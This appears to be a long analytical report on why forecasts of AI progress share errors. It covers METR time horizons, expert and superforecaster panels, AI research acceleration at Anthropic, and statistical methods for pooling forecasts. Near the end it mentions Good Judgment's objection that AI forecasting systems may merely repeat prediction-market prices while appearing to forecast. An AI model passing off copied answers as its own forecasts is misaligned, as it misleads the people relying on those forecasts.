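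A time horizon describes how hard a task is, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the people it times are closer to new hires than to someone who already knows the project. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, unlike most jobs.

In April 2026, when LEAP's panellists started answering, the longest measured 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of December implies that the horizon would double about every 216 days. This is almost the same as the historical rate of about 210 days that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). He also estimated that the horizon had doubled faster more recently, about every 185 days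 in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Doubling every 135 days would have given a forecast of about 5.6 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

The panellists' medians agree with the slower trend, though they may not have calculated anything, and the faster trend was public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The starting figure of 1.5 hours was already out of date, because METR takes at least a week or two to test a model and doesn't test them all. Every panellist started from the same old number, just as the AI Digest participants had all started from an old revenue figure.

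METR's tasks then became too easy for the best models. According to the page that reported the Mythos result, the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published a version with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The working week is probably the 50 per cent horizon, so it is not directly comparable with LEAP's 3.4 hours.

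In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The gap between 3 hours 6 minutes and 3.4 hours therefore means little. It is harder to dismiss that a model got there in May, when the panel expected it in December.

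Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that is right, the horizon should have grown more slowly once the best models passed 30 minutes, but it grew faster.

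### When the trend bends

On a logarithmic scale, the history of the time horizon is close to a straight line, and most forecasters extend that line. They may disagree about where it starts or how much noise surrounds it, but averaging their forecasts removes much of that disagreement. If the line becomes steeper, everyone who extended the old one is too low by the same factor, and that factor grows with time. The table compares a horizon that doubles every seven months with one that doubles every four.

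| Months ahead | Growth at the old pace | Growth at the new pace | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 64 | 5.9 |

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, underestimated AI progress in a public forecast in January 2026. The best 50 per cent horizon was then about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress had looked faster, so Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. In February METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

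If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours at the end of December, counting a working week as 40 hours. January's forecast would then be about half that figure and March's at least double it. This check is rough because the horizon's level is so uncertain, and Cotra doubted that anyone could measure it by then. March's revision still looks like an overcorrection, even though the forecaster knew the measure well and had just learned that the trend was faster.

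Todd describes a milder version of the problem. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, and Todd often forecast halfway between the two. This is a sensible way to handle two possible trends, but the forecast will miss if either trend holds, and everyone who hedges this way will miss in the same direction.

There were good reasons to expect a slower year, since forecasts of a jump had just proved wrong. Greenblatt had thought a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was a reasonable possibility, but the best model at that point reached a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 looked only somewhat faster than before.

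In November 2026, METR reported that the pace of progress had changed again, at least at one company. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend in October 2025 would have predicted that Anthropic needed a year to reach the level it reached in about six months.

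Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI itself. Depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much it supports the conclusion.

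Epoch AI's own index also points to a faster pace, this time for a public model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A single score above the trend is weak evidence, since some scores would land above it even if the pace had not changed.

The bend surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear. Outside forecasters all lacked this data, and averaging their forecasts could not have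 supplied it.

Extrapolating the recent, faster trend can mislead forecasters as easily as extrapolating the old one did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the speed-up feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also explains why that might not happen. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A forecaster who extends the past year's trend is assuming that this help will keep growing.

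### The forecasts that ran too fast

Todd found that few people other than the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and that the leaders had been only slightly so. Events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves rapidly. Todd cites an estimate that progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario describes the course of events its team thought most likely, and their median forecast was later. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence.

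Opinion on the scenario has changed with each new result. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's post about GPT-5 thought the scenario was failing badly. One read its curve as reaching an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, when GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another noted that the best SWE-bench score was 75 per cent and the scenario required 85 by the end of that month. The horizon did lag that curve, reaching 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026.

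Revenue, however, was higher than forecast. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. By November, Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up in AI research was several months ahead of the scenario.

### Slower effects than the scores suggest

A forecaster can expect AI to score well on benchmarks and still expect the world to change slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who argued for timelines of several decades because benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing people's work. Erdil's estimate has since shortened, to a median of 2040 for full automation in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

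Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

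METR's November update contains evidence for that gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its index.

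*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Estimates based on METR's measure put the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success at 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's forecast is more than 110 times the length in either company's data. According to Naam, the gap grew between June and October.

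Part of that gap was predictable. METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, so a model that matches METR's trend can still fall far short in an office. Naam's figures are evidence against treating the time horizon as a forecast of what AI would do in a company, but much weaker evidence against forecasts of the time horizon itself.

Cautious forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate so far. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The AI Digest participants, who were right about much of the technology, expected the share of Americans who call AI the country's main problem to reach 2 per cent, but it barely rose.

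Two results are harder to reconcile with slow effects. The first is METR's finding at Anthropic, which, if it holds, shows an effect on real work, though in an industry whose workers build the tools and can check many results automatically. The second is revenue, which exceeded the forecasts of the AI Digest participants, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027*. High sales show that customers expect to gain from AI, and the gains may take years to appear in output. But a forecaster who expected firms to adopt AI slowly should also have expected them to be slower to pay for it.

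## Where shared error enters AI forecasts, and what aggregation can do about it

Pollsters have traced their shared misses to voters who refuse to answer, firms that adjust their samples in similar ways, and corrections that can fit the last election better than the next. Forecasts of AI progress could share errors for similar reasons. Researchers have measured some of these effects in AI forecasting, while others are only plausible.

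### Who takes part

A pollster can tell that a sample contains too few Republicans because officials publish how many people voted for each party. But there is no agreed list of AI experts, and nobody knows what share of them expects rapid progress. So the organisers of an expert panel can't tell whether it has too many optimists, and they have no target to weight it to.

Panels recruited in different ways give very different answers. The median date for human-level AI was 2030 among AI Digest's participants and 2050 among LEAP's experts, so at least one will be wrong by ten years or more. The gap doesn't show how biased each panel is, which will remain unknown until the milestones arrive.

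Recruitment cannot be the whole story, because the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated the AI results.

### Extending the same chart

Polls that weight to the same targets share any error in those targets. Similarly, many AI forecasters rely on METR's chart of task lengths. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk from about 2025 hosted by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, extended the chart's seven-month doubling time. On that trend, a model would be able to complete a full day's work with a 50% success rate by early 2027. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the milestone probably arrived about a year early. Forecasters who extended the same trend were late by about the same amount.

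The best measurement of a shared input's effect comes from AI Digest's revenue question, where an outdated starting figure may account for two fifths of the miss. The contribution of METR's chart to errors about task length is harder to estimate, but a panel's organisers could test it by showing the chart to only half the members.

### Seeing the crowd's answer

Forecasting websites make herding possible by giving users a number to copy. Metaculus displays the median of its users' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Spiro cites experiments in which people's estimates became less diverse, and their average less accurate, when they saw each other's estimates. Because of this risk, Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots that compete with them.

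There is less evidence on AI questions. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters converged on forecasts of AI spending that were probably too low, but this is only one question, and discussion may have persuaded people without anybody copying. AAPOR's test for pollsters would also work on Metaculus, because the site keeps the history of each question. If users herd, new forecasts should be closer to the median that was visible at the time than to forecasts made independently of it.

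### Three scenarios with no slower option

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday. One critic objected that this was already very fast, that panellists could not choose anything slower, and that the label would make them think of it as a minimum. A member of the research team replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

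The form of the question caused a second problem. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which gives the organisers a way to settle the question. They did not give the probability of each scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as a 23 per cent chance. Suppose a panellist sees a 51 per cent chance of change so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid", and a 49 per cent chance that nobody would. The most likely vote share for "rapid" is then 100 per cent, but the probability of rapid progress is 51 per cent. Two people with the same beliefs could write either number, depending on how they read the question. In December 2025 the Institute changed its report to describe the figure as a share of panellists.

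How much the scenarios changed LEAP's answers is unknown, but wording has greatly changed answers to related questions. In a survey the Institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in odds, next to examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. A survey that used only one version would have hidden this 750,000-fold difference.

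### Patel's change of mind

A forecaster who has just underestimated AI progress may overestimate it next time, as Cotra probably did in March 2026. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers, announced a larger change in his forecast. Early in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Three months of rapid progress persuaded him that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

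Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives reasons beyond having been wrong. AI is best at problems whose answers are easy to check, and it has solved hundreds of important ones in mathematics. Mathematicians also want understanding, so solving problems is only part of their job. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, even if nobody understands why, so the same ability should take AI further in AI research than in mathematics. Patel cites signs that this has begun, including that the tenth of OpenAI researchers who use AI most used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 by the end of August.

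That last figure measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they work. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel adds that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still holds that view but now thinks AI research can speed up anyway.

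A pollster who corrects for the last miss assumes that it will happen again, whereas Patel describes a mechanism that others can check. The case still resembles polling because forecasters all saw the same breakthroughs in the same few months. Many of them therefore had a reason to revise in the same direction at once, and if the breakthroughs were misleading, they will be wrong together. This is plausible, but one person's revision cannot establish it. Forecasters also still disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, gives more than 50 per cent.

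### How forecasting AI differs from polling

In the last weeks of a campaign, little time is left for events to change the result, so most of the shared error in polls comes from how pollsters measured opinion. A forecast about AI in 2030, by contrast, depends on research, spending and policy decisions that nobody has made yet.

The shared error in a forecast also grows with how far ahead it looks. Suppose it is unclear whether the length of the tasks AI can do will double every seven months or every four. A crowd that settles on the rate halfway between the two will be wrong by a factor of 1.6 after one year, 3.8 after three and 9 after five, whichever rate turns out to be right. Polls, by contrast, had errors of about the same size a month before the vote as a week before. Long-range AI forecasts also build up a track record more slowly. The study of state-level polls drew on 608 contests,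 whereas a panel that names 2050 may wait decades for a single result.

Averaging can help AI forecasters more than pollsters because AI forecasts vary more. Polls of a close state typically differ by only a few points, but AI experts can disagree by 50 points about the probability of the same event. Such a wide spread means that their individual errors are large, and averaging can remove much of that error. The spread doesn't show how large their shared error is.

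### AI models as forecasters

Organisations increasingly use language models to make forecasts, and a model is cheap enough to run hundreds of times. The benefit of combining these forecasts depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Spiro concluded from an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models that consulting all three is barely better than consulting one.

That conclusion does not follow from the correlation alone, because unpredictable outcomes raise it too. Suppose again that every question is a fair coin flip. Two forecasters both say about 50 per cent, but each adds random noise of their own, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (0.1). The outcome, 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25 and goes into both errors, while the noise adds 0.01 to each. Their correlation is therefore

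0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96

These forecasters have nothing in common except the event. Averaging many like them would remove nearly all of their noise, even though a correlation of 0.96 makes averaging look almost useless. The remaining error is the coin's own randomness, which no forecaster can remove.

The Metaculus crowd answered the same 568 questions, and its Brier score of 0.084 sets an upper limit on how much of the models' error came from outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. Once each model's average lean is removed, the models' errors have a variance of about 0.163, of which a pair of models shares about 0.125, giving the correlation of 0.77. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures leaves at least 0.041 of shared error out of 0.079 of avoidable error, a correlation of about 0.5. The avoidable errors of the three models therefore correlate at between 0.5 and 0.77, which makes the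 models equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 independent forecasters.

This estimate is rough. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions because the models may have seen their answers in training, which would distort the estimate. The models also had only each question's title and background, while the crowd could follow the news. Some of the models' shared error may come from not having the news, and giving each model a search tool might reduce it.

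Estimation questions avoid the problem of chance because their answers are already fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compares 15 models on such questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.83 on average, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. On three of the four question sets, pooling the models left their bias almost unchanged. If the models' biases had been unrelated, pooling would have cut the bias to about a quarter of its size. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of this, since removing the 5.5 per cent of items that looked mislabelled made little difference.

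Choosing models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The rate is higher for models from the same developer, but also among the most accurate models. The study of estimation questions found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not settle how much the developer matters.

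### Do people pick up the models' mistakes?

Language models could also make human forecasters less independent if many people consult the same few. Spiro's test of Metaculus forecasts before and after ChatGPT appeared found no clear influence, but the estimate was imprecise. When the models' answer was 10 points away from the crowd's, the crowd's extra movement towards it could have been anywhere from −0.3 to +0.7 points. The crowd's forecasts also did not become less varied. However, Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their median would hide copying by a minority.

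Spiro also compared human and model biases by subject. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models both put the chance of "yes" about 25 points too high on technology questions. Their biases across five subjects correlated at 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned human biases from human writing. After ChatGPT, the crowd was 8 points too low on technology. But there were only 16 technology questions before ChatGPT and 8 after, and a test for a change in the overall resemblance between human and model biases found nothing significant. If the reversal is real, it is another case in which subtracting the last error would have made the next forecast worse.

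### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

Metaculus runs tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. In their head-to-head score, zero means the two sides did equally well and a negative number means the professionals did better. In the summer of 2026, the ten best bots, pooled, scored −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), about as far behind as the selected bot team was in the third quarter of 2024, when it scored −11.3.

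Metaculus had already compared teams of different sizes in the spring. The best single bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear difference among those sizes. Teams of 30 or more were clearly worse. Metaculus chose the members by their scores on other questions, so the small teams' advantage did not come from luck on the questions used to score them.

Shared error explains why ten bots did little better than two. It cannot by itself explain why 274 did worse, because adding equally good forecasters never makes an average worse, however correlated they are. Metaculus points to the lower skill of the additional bots, which fits, but weak members do this much damage only if their errors are correlated too. Suppose ten good bots each have a squared error of 1, and 264 weak ones have a squared error of 2. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.5, the average of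 the ten has an error of 0.55 and the average of all 274 has 0.98. If the weak bots' errors were unrelated to everyone else's, the average of all 274 would have an error of about 0.01. (Metaculus pools most forecasts by the median, which withstands a few bad members but not a majority that errs together.)

Many of the weaker bots shared a prompt. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring, using different language models with the same prompt, and only one of them reached the top 20. The prompt includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for most questions, but on a fast-moving subject it could push all 62 bots in the same direction, though nobody has shown that it did.

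### Choosing forecasters whose errors differ

A weak forecaster can still be worth adding if its errors are different enough. Averaging a model with an equally accurate one cuts the typical error by only 2.5 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it with a model whose typical error is 20 per cent larger cuts the error by about 15 per cent if the correlation is 0.2. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, draws the same conclusion from published results. It also reports that AI agents given separate evidence avoid herding and revise their forecasts more substantially than agents that all read the same material.

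*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's benchmark to test which models to combine when the number of forecasts is fixed. Many leading models made such similar predictions that another forecast from the same group added little. The best combinations mixed accurate models with less similar ones, and xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than expected from its accuracy alone. The most successful open-source bot in the spring tournament, which came eleventh, included Grok for that reason.

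To choose forecasters in this way, organisers need many settled questions that the same forecasters answered, so that they can estimate how the forecasters' errors correlate. This is feasible for models, which can answer hundreds of questions at once. It is much harder for human panels on AI progress, because few questions have settled and many people answer only some of them.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem with models of COVID-19 cases. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that the pooled forecast would have beaten a simple baseline by 97 per cent if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, but the actual improvement was 34 per cent. The 97 per cent seems to refer to squared error, since pooling 28 independent models would improve the typical error by a little over 80 per cent. The shortfall is large by either measure.

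AI systems may also share errors by copying the same human source. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, although the superforecasters' answers date from 2024. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that systems may simply be repeating the market price, and cites a correlation of 0.994 for GPT-4.5. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. If the objection is right, however, pooling these systems' forecasts would not remove an error in the market price, because they would all share it.

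### Allowing for an error of unknown direction

Election forecasters now deal with shared error mainly by adding it to their models. *The Economist*'s model for 2020, which Gelman (2021) describes in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, allowed for the possibility that all the polls were wrong about Joe Biden's support by up to about 3 points in either direction. The actual error was about 2 points. The model gave Biden a 97 per cent chance of winning and a range of 259 to 415 electoral votes, and he won 306. The allowance widened the range enough to include this result without moving the forecast towards Trump.

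To allow for shared error in a forecast's range, a modeller needs only the typical size of past shared errors, not their direction. AI Digest's one-year-ahead forecasts give a first estimate for AI benchmarks. For the four scores that run from 0 to 100 per cent, the median forecasts typically missed by about 0.65 on the logit scale. A median forecast of 60 per cent should therefore have a range of roughly 44 to 74 per cent for shared error alone, however many people took part.

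That allowance is based on four scores from one unusual panel in one year. This is weaker evidence than the six elections behind Sam Wang's allowance in 2016. It also applies only to forecasts one year ahead. No record exists for forecasts of a date such as 2040, so any allowance for them is a judgment.

### When to push an average away from the middle

Averages of probabilities are often not extreme enough, because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Extremizing moves the average further in the direction it already leans. Suppose an event has a base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past) of 50 per cent. Two forecasters each find a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70 per cent. Together the two pieces justify about 84 per cent, but the average is still 70 per cent. If both had found the same piece, 70 per cent would be correct. The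 table gives the right combined forecast in three such cases.

| Base rate | Each forecaster says | If both saw the same evidence | If they saw separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 36% |

The last row shows why the starting point for extremizing matters. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines extremizing as a move away from 50 per cent, which would lower a forecast of 20 per cent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) defines it as a move away from the base rate, which raises the forecast, the right direction here. Its example is Phoenix, where it rains on about a tenth of days, so a 40 per cent forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30 per cent one.

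*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) applies the idea to quantities as well as probabilities:

adjusted forecast = base value + α × (average forecast − base value)

The adjustment extremizes the average if α is greater than 1 and pulls it back if α is less than 1. Forecasters can learn both numbers from a series of similar problems. The method also assumes that forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time. Under similar assumptions, the 2015 study of information diversity proves that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm.

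Forecasts of AI progress often fail these conditions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of the Olympiad gold medal that AI won in 2025. A common form of extremizing, which doubles the logit of a forecast, would have cut that to 0.06 per cent. The loss would have been smaller on AI Digest's three questions about OpenAI's danger ratings, where all three events happened. Extremizing would have improved the forecasts of 60 and 65 per cent but lowered the 30 per cent forecast to 16, worsening the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.29.

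These examples are few, but people who read the same announcements and extend the same chart have little separate evidence to combine, which is a reason to keep α close to 1. There is also no agreed base rate for questions such as whether AI will pass a particular test within a year, so an organiser who defaults to 50 per cent may push the average the wrong way.

### Asking what others will say

In 2019, the decision researchers Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed another way to correct for shared information. Each forecaster gives an estimate and also predicts the average estimate of the others. Suppose everyone has seen a trend chart that points to a benchmark score of 40. Each forecaster also has private evidence, which on average points to 60, the true result. If they all give the chart and their private evidence equal weight, their estimates average 50. When predicting the others' estimates,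 each forecaster knows the others have seen the chart but has to guess what their private evidence points to. The best guess is the forecaster's own estimate, so the predictions average 45, halfway between 40 and 50.

The gap of 5 shows that the chart has pulled the answers down. The simplest correction adds the gap to the average, which gives 55. Dividing the gap by the weight on private evidence, here one half, gives a correction of 10, which raises the average to the true value of 60. If people have no private evidence, the gap is zero and the method does not change the average.

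The data this method needs would be easier to collect for AI forecasts than a long track record, because a survey only has to add a question asking forecasters to predict one another's answers. Participants in the 2022 tournament already did this. But the method can correct only for evidence that forecasters know they share. If their private evidence is wrong in the same direction, for example because they all underestimate how much a larger model will improve, the correction will move the average towards the wrong answer.

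The Bias, Information, Noise model, which Ville Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, splits forecasters' performance into three parts to explain why one group beats another. Bias is a consistent lean towards "yes" or "no", information is how closely forecasts follow the outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes. Applying the model to large geopolitical tournaments showed that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters each helped to a surprising degree by reducing noise.

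Averaging forecasts reduces only noise, and correcting bias may not help much. By Spiro's figures, removing GPT-4o's average bias of 11.8 points would improve its Brier score only from 0.183 to 0.169, still twice the crowd's 0.084. Most of the gap with the crowd must come from noise and missing information. To separate those two in forecasts of AI progress, researchers would need several groups to answer many settled questions of the same kind. The 2022 tournament had only four AI tests, which is far too few.

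### Trend lines as a check

A trend line doesn't depend on expert opinion or fashion, so its errors can differ from those of a panel. For example, Scott Alexander notes in his blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the top human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The 2026 results from ForecastBench and Metaculus are close to that prediction, although neither shows AI clearly ahead of the best human forecasters.

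The MIT talk extended a line just as faithfully, but its forecast was about a year late. Anyone who uses a trend has to choose which series to follow, when it starts, and whether to extend it as a straight line or a curve. These choices can matter more than the noise in the data, as they did for the 2022 estimates of AI spending. Publishing the line before a survey starts would at least stop the survey's organisers from choosing the version that later fits best.

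Panellists then have to say why they depart from the trend line, which makes their reasons easier to check. If the panel does not see the line, the organisers can average it with the panel's forecast. Gelman cites research on the 2020 election in which an average of polls and prediction markets did better than either alone, because polls and markets draw on different information. Averaging should help AI forecasts in the same way only if the panel has not already built the trend into its answers, and many panellists have.

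## How hindsight changes the verdict on forecasters

To correct a panel of forecasters, or to choose between two panels, people first have to judge how well the forecasters did. They usually do this after they know what happened, which distorts their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes them think the outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes them rate a decision by its result, even when they know exactly what the odds were at the time.

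### What people think they would have said

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in experiments first published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that reported a different one of the outcomes as true, so three of those groups received a false report.

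Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Reading a result raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points, and this shift was the largest. The reported result also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who read of a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution only after defeats, while those who read of a Gurkha victory gave that fact much less weight.

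It can be reasonable to raise a probability after learning a result. Someone who knows of two Gurkha victories in four similar wars, and then hears of another, should expect the Gurkhas to win more often in future. Fischhoff acknowledges this, but such learning cannot easily explain the later experiments. New students read the passages with an outcome and had to answer as if they did not know it. Their answers still leaned towards the reported outcome by 9.2 points. Others had to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, and their guesses leaned towards it by 8.7 points.

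People also misremember their own forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events that hadn't. Many events that they had originally called very unlikely did take place, but they remembered calling almost none of those events very unlikely.

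The size of the effect is less certain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a similar average difference of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Both reviews found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, so the effect on elections may be smaller than these averages.

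FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiment and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 when it pooled all the comparisons. The other failed attempt, from 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may use the same data. Hindsight bias is therefore a plausible explanation for a harsh verdict on a forecaster, but it may not explain any particular one.

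### A good decision with a bad result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether a decision's result affects people's opinion of it even when they know the probabilities. Twenty students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the result.

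Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count when rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, yet all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

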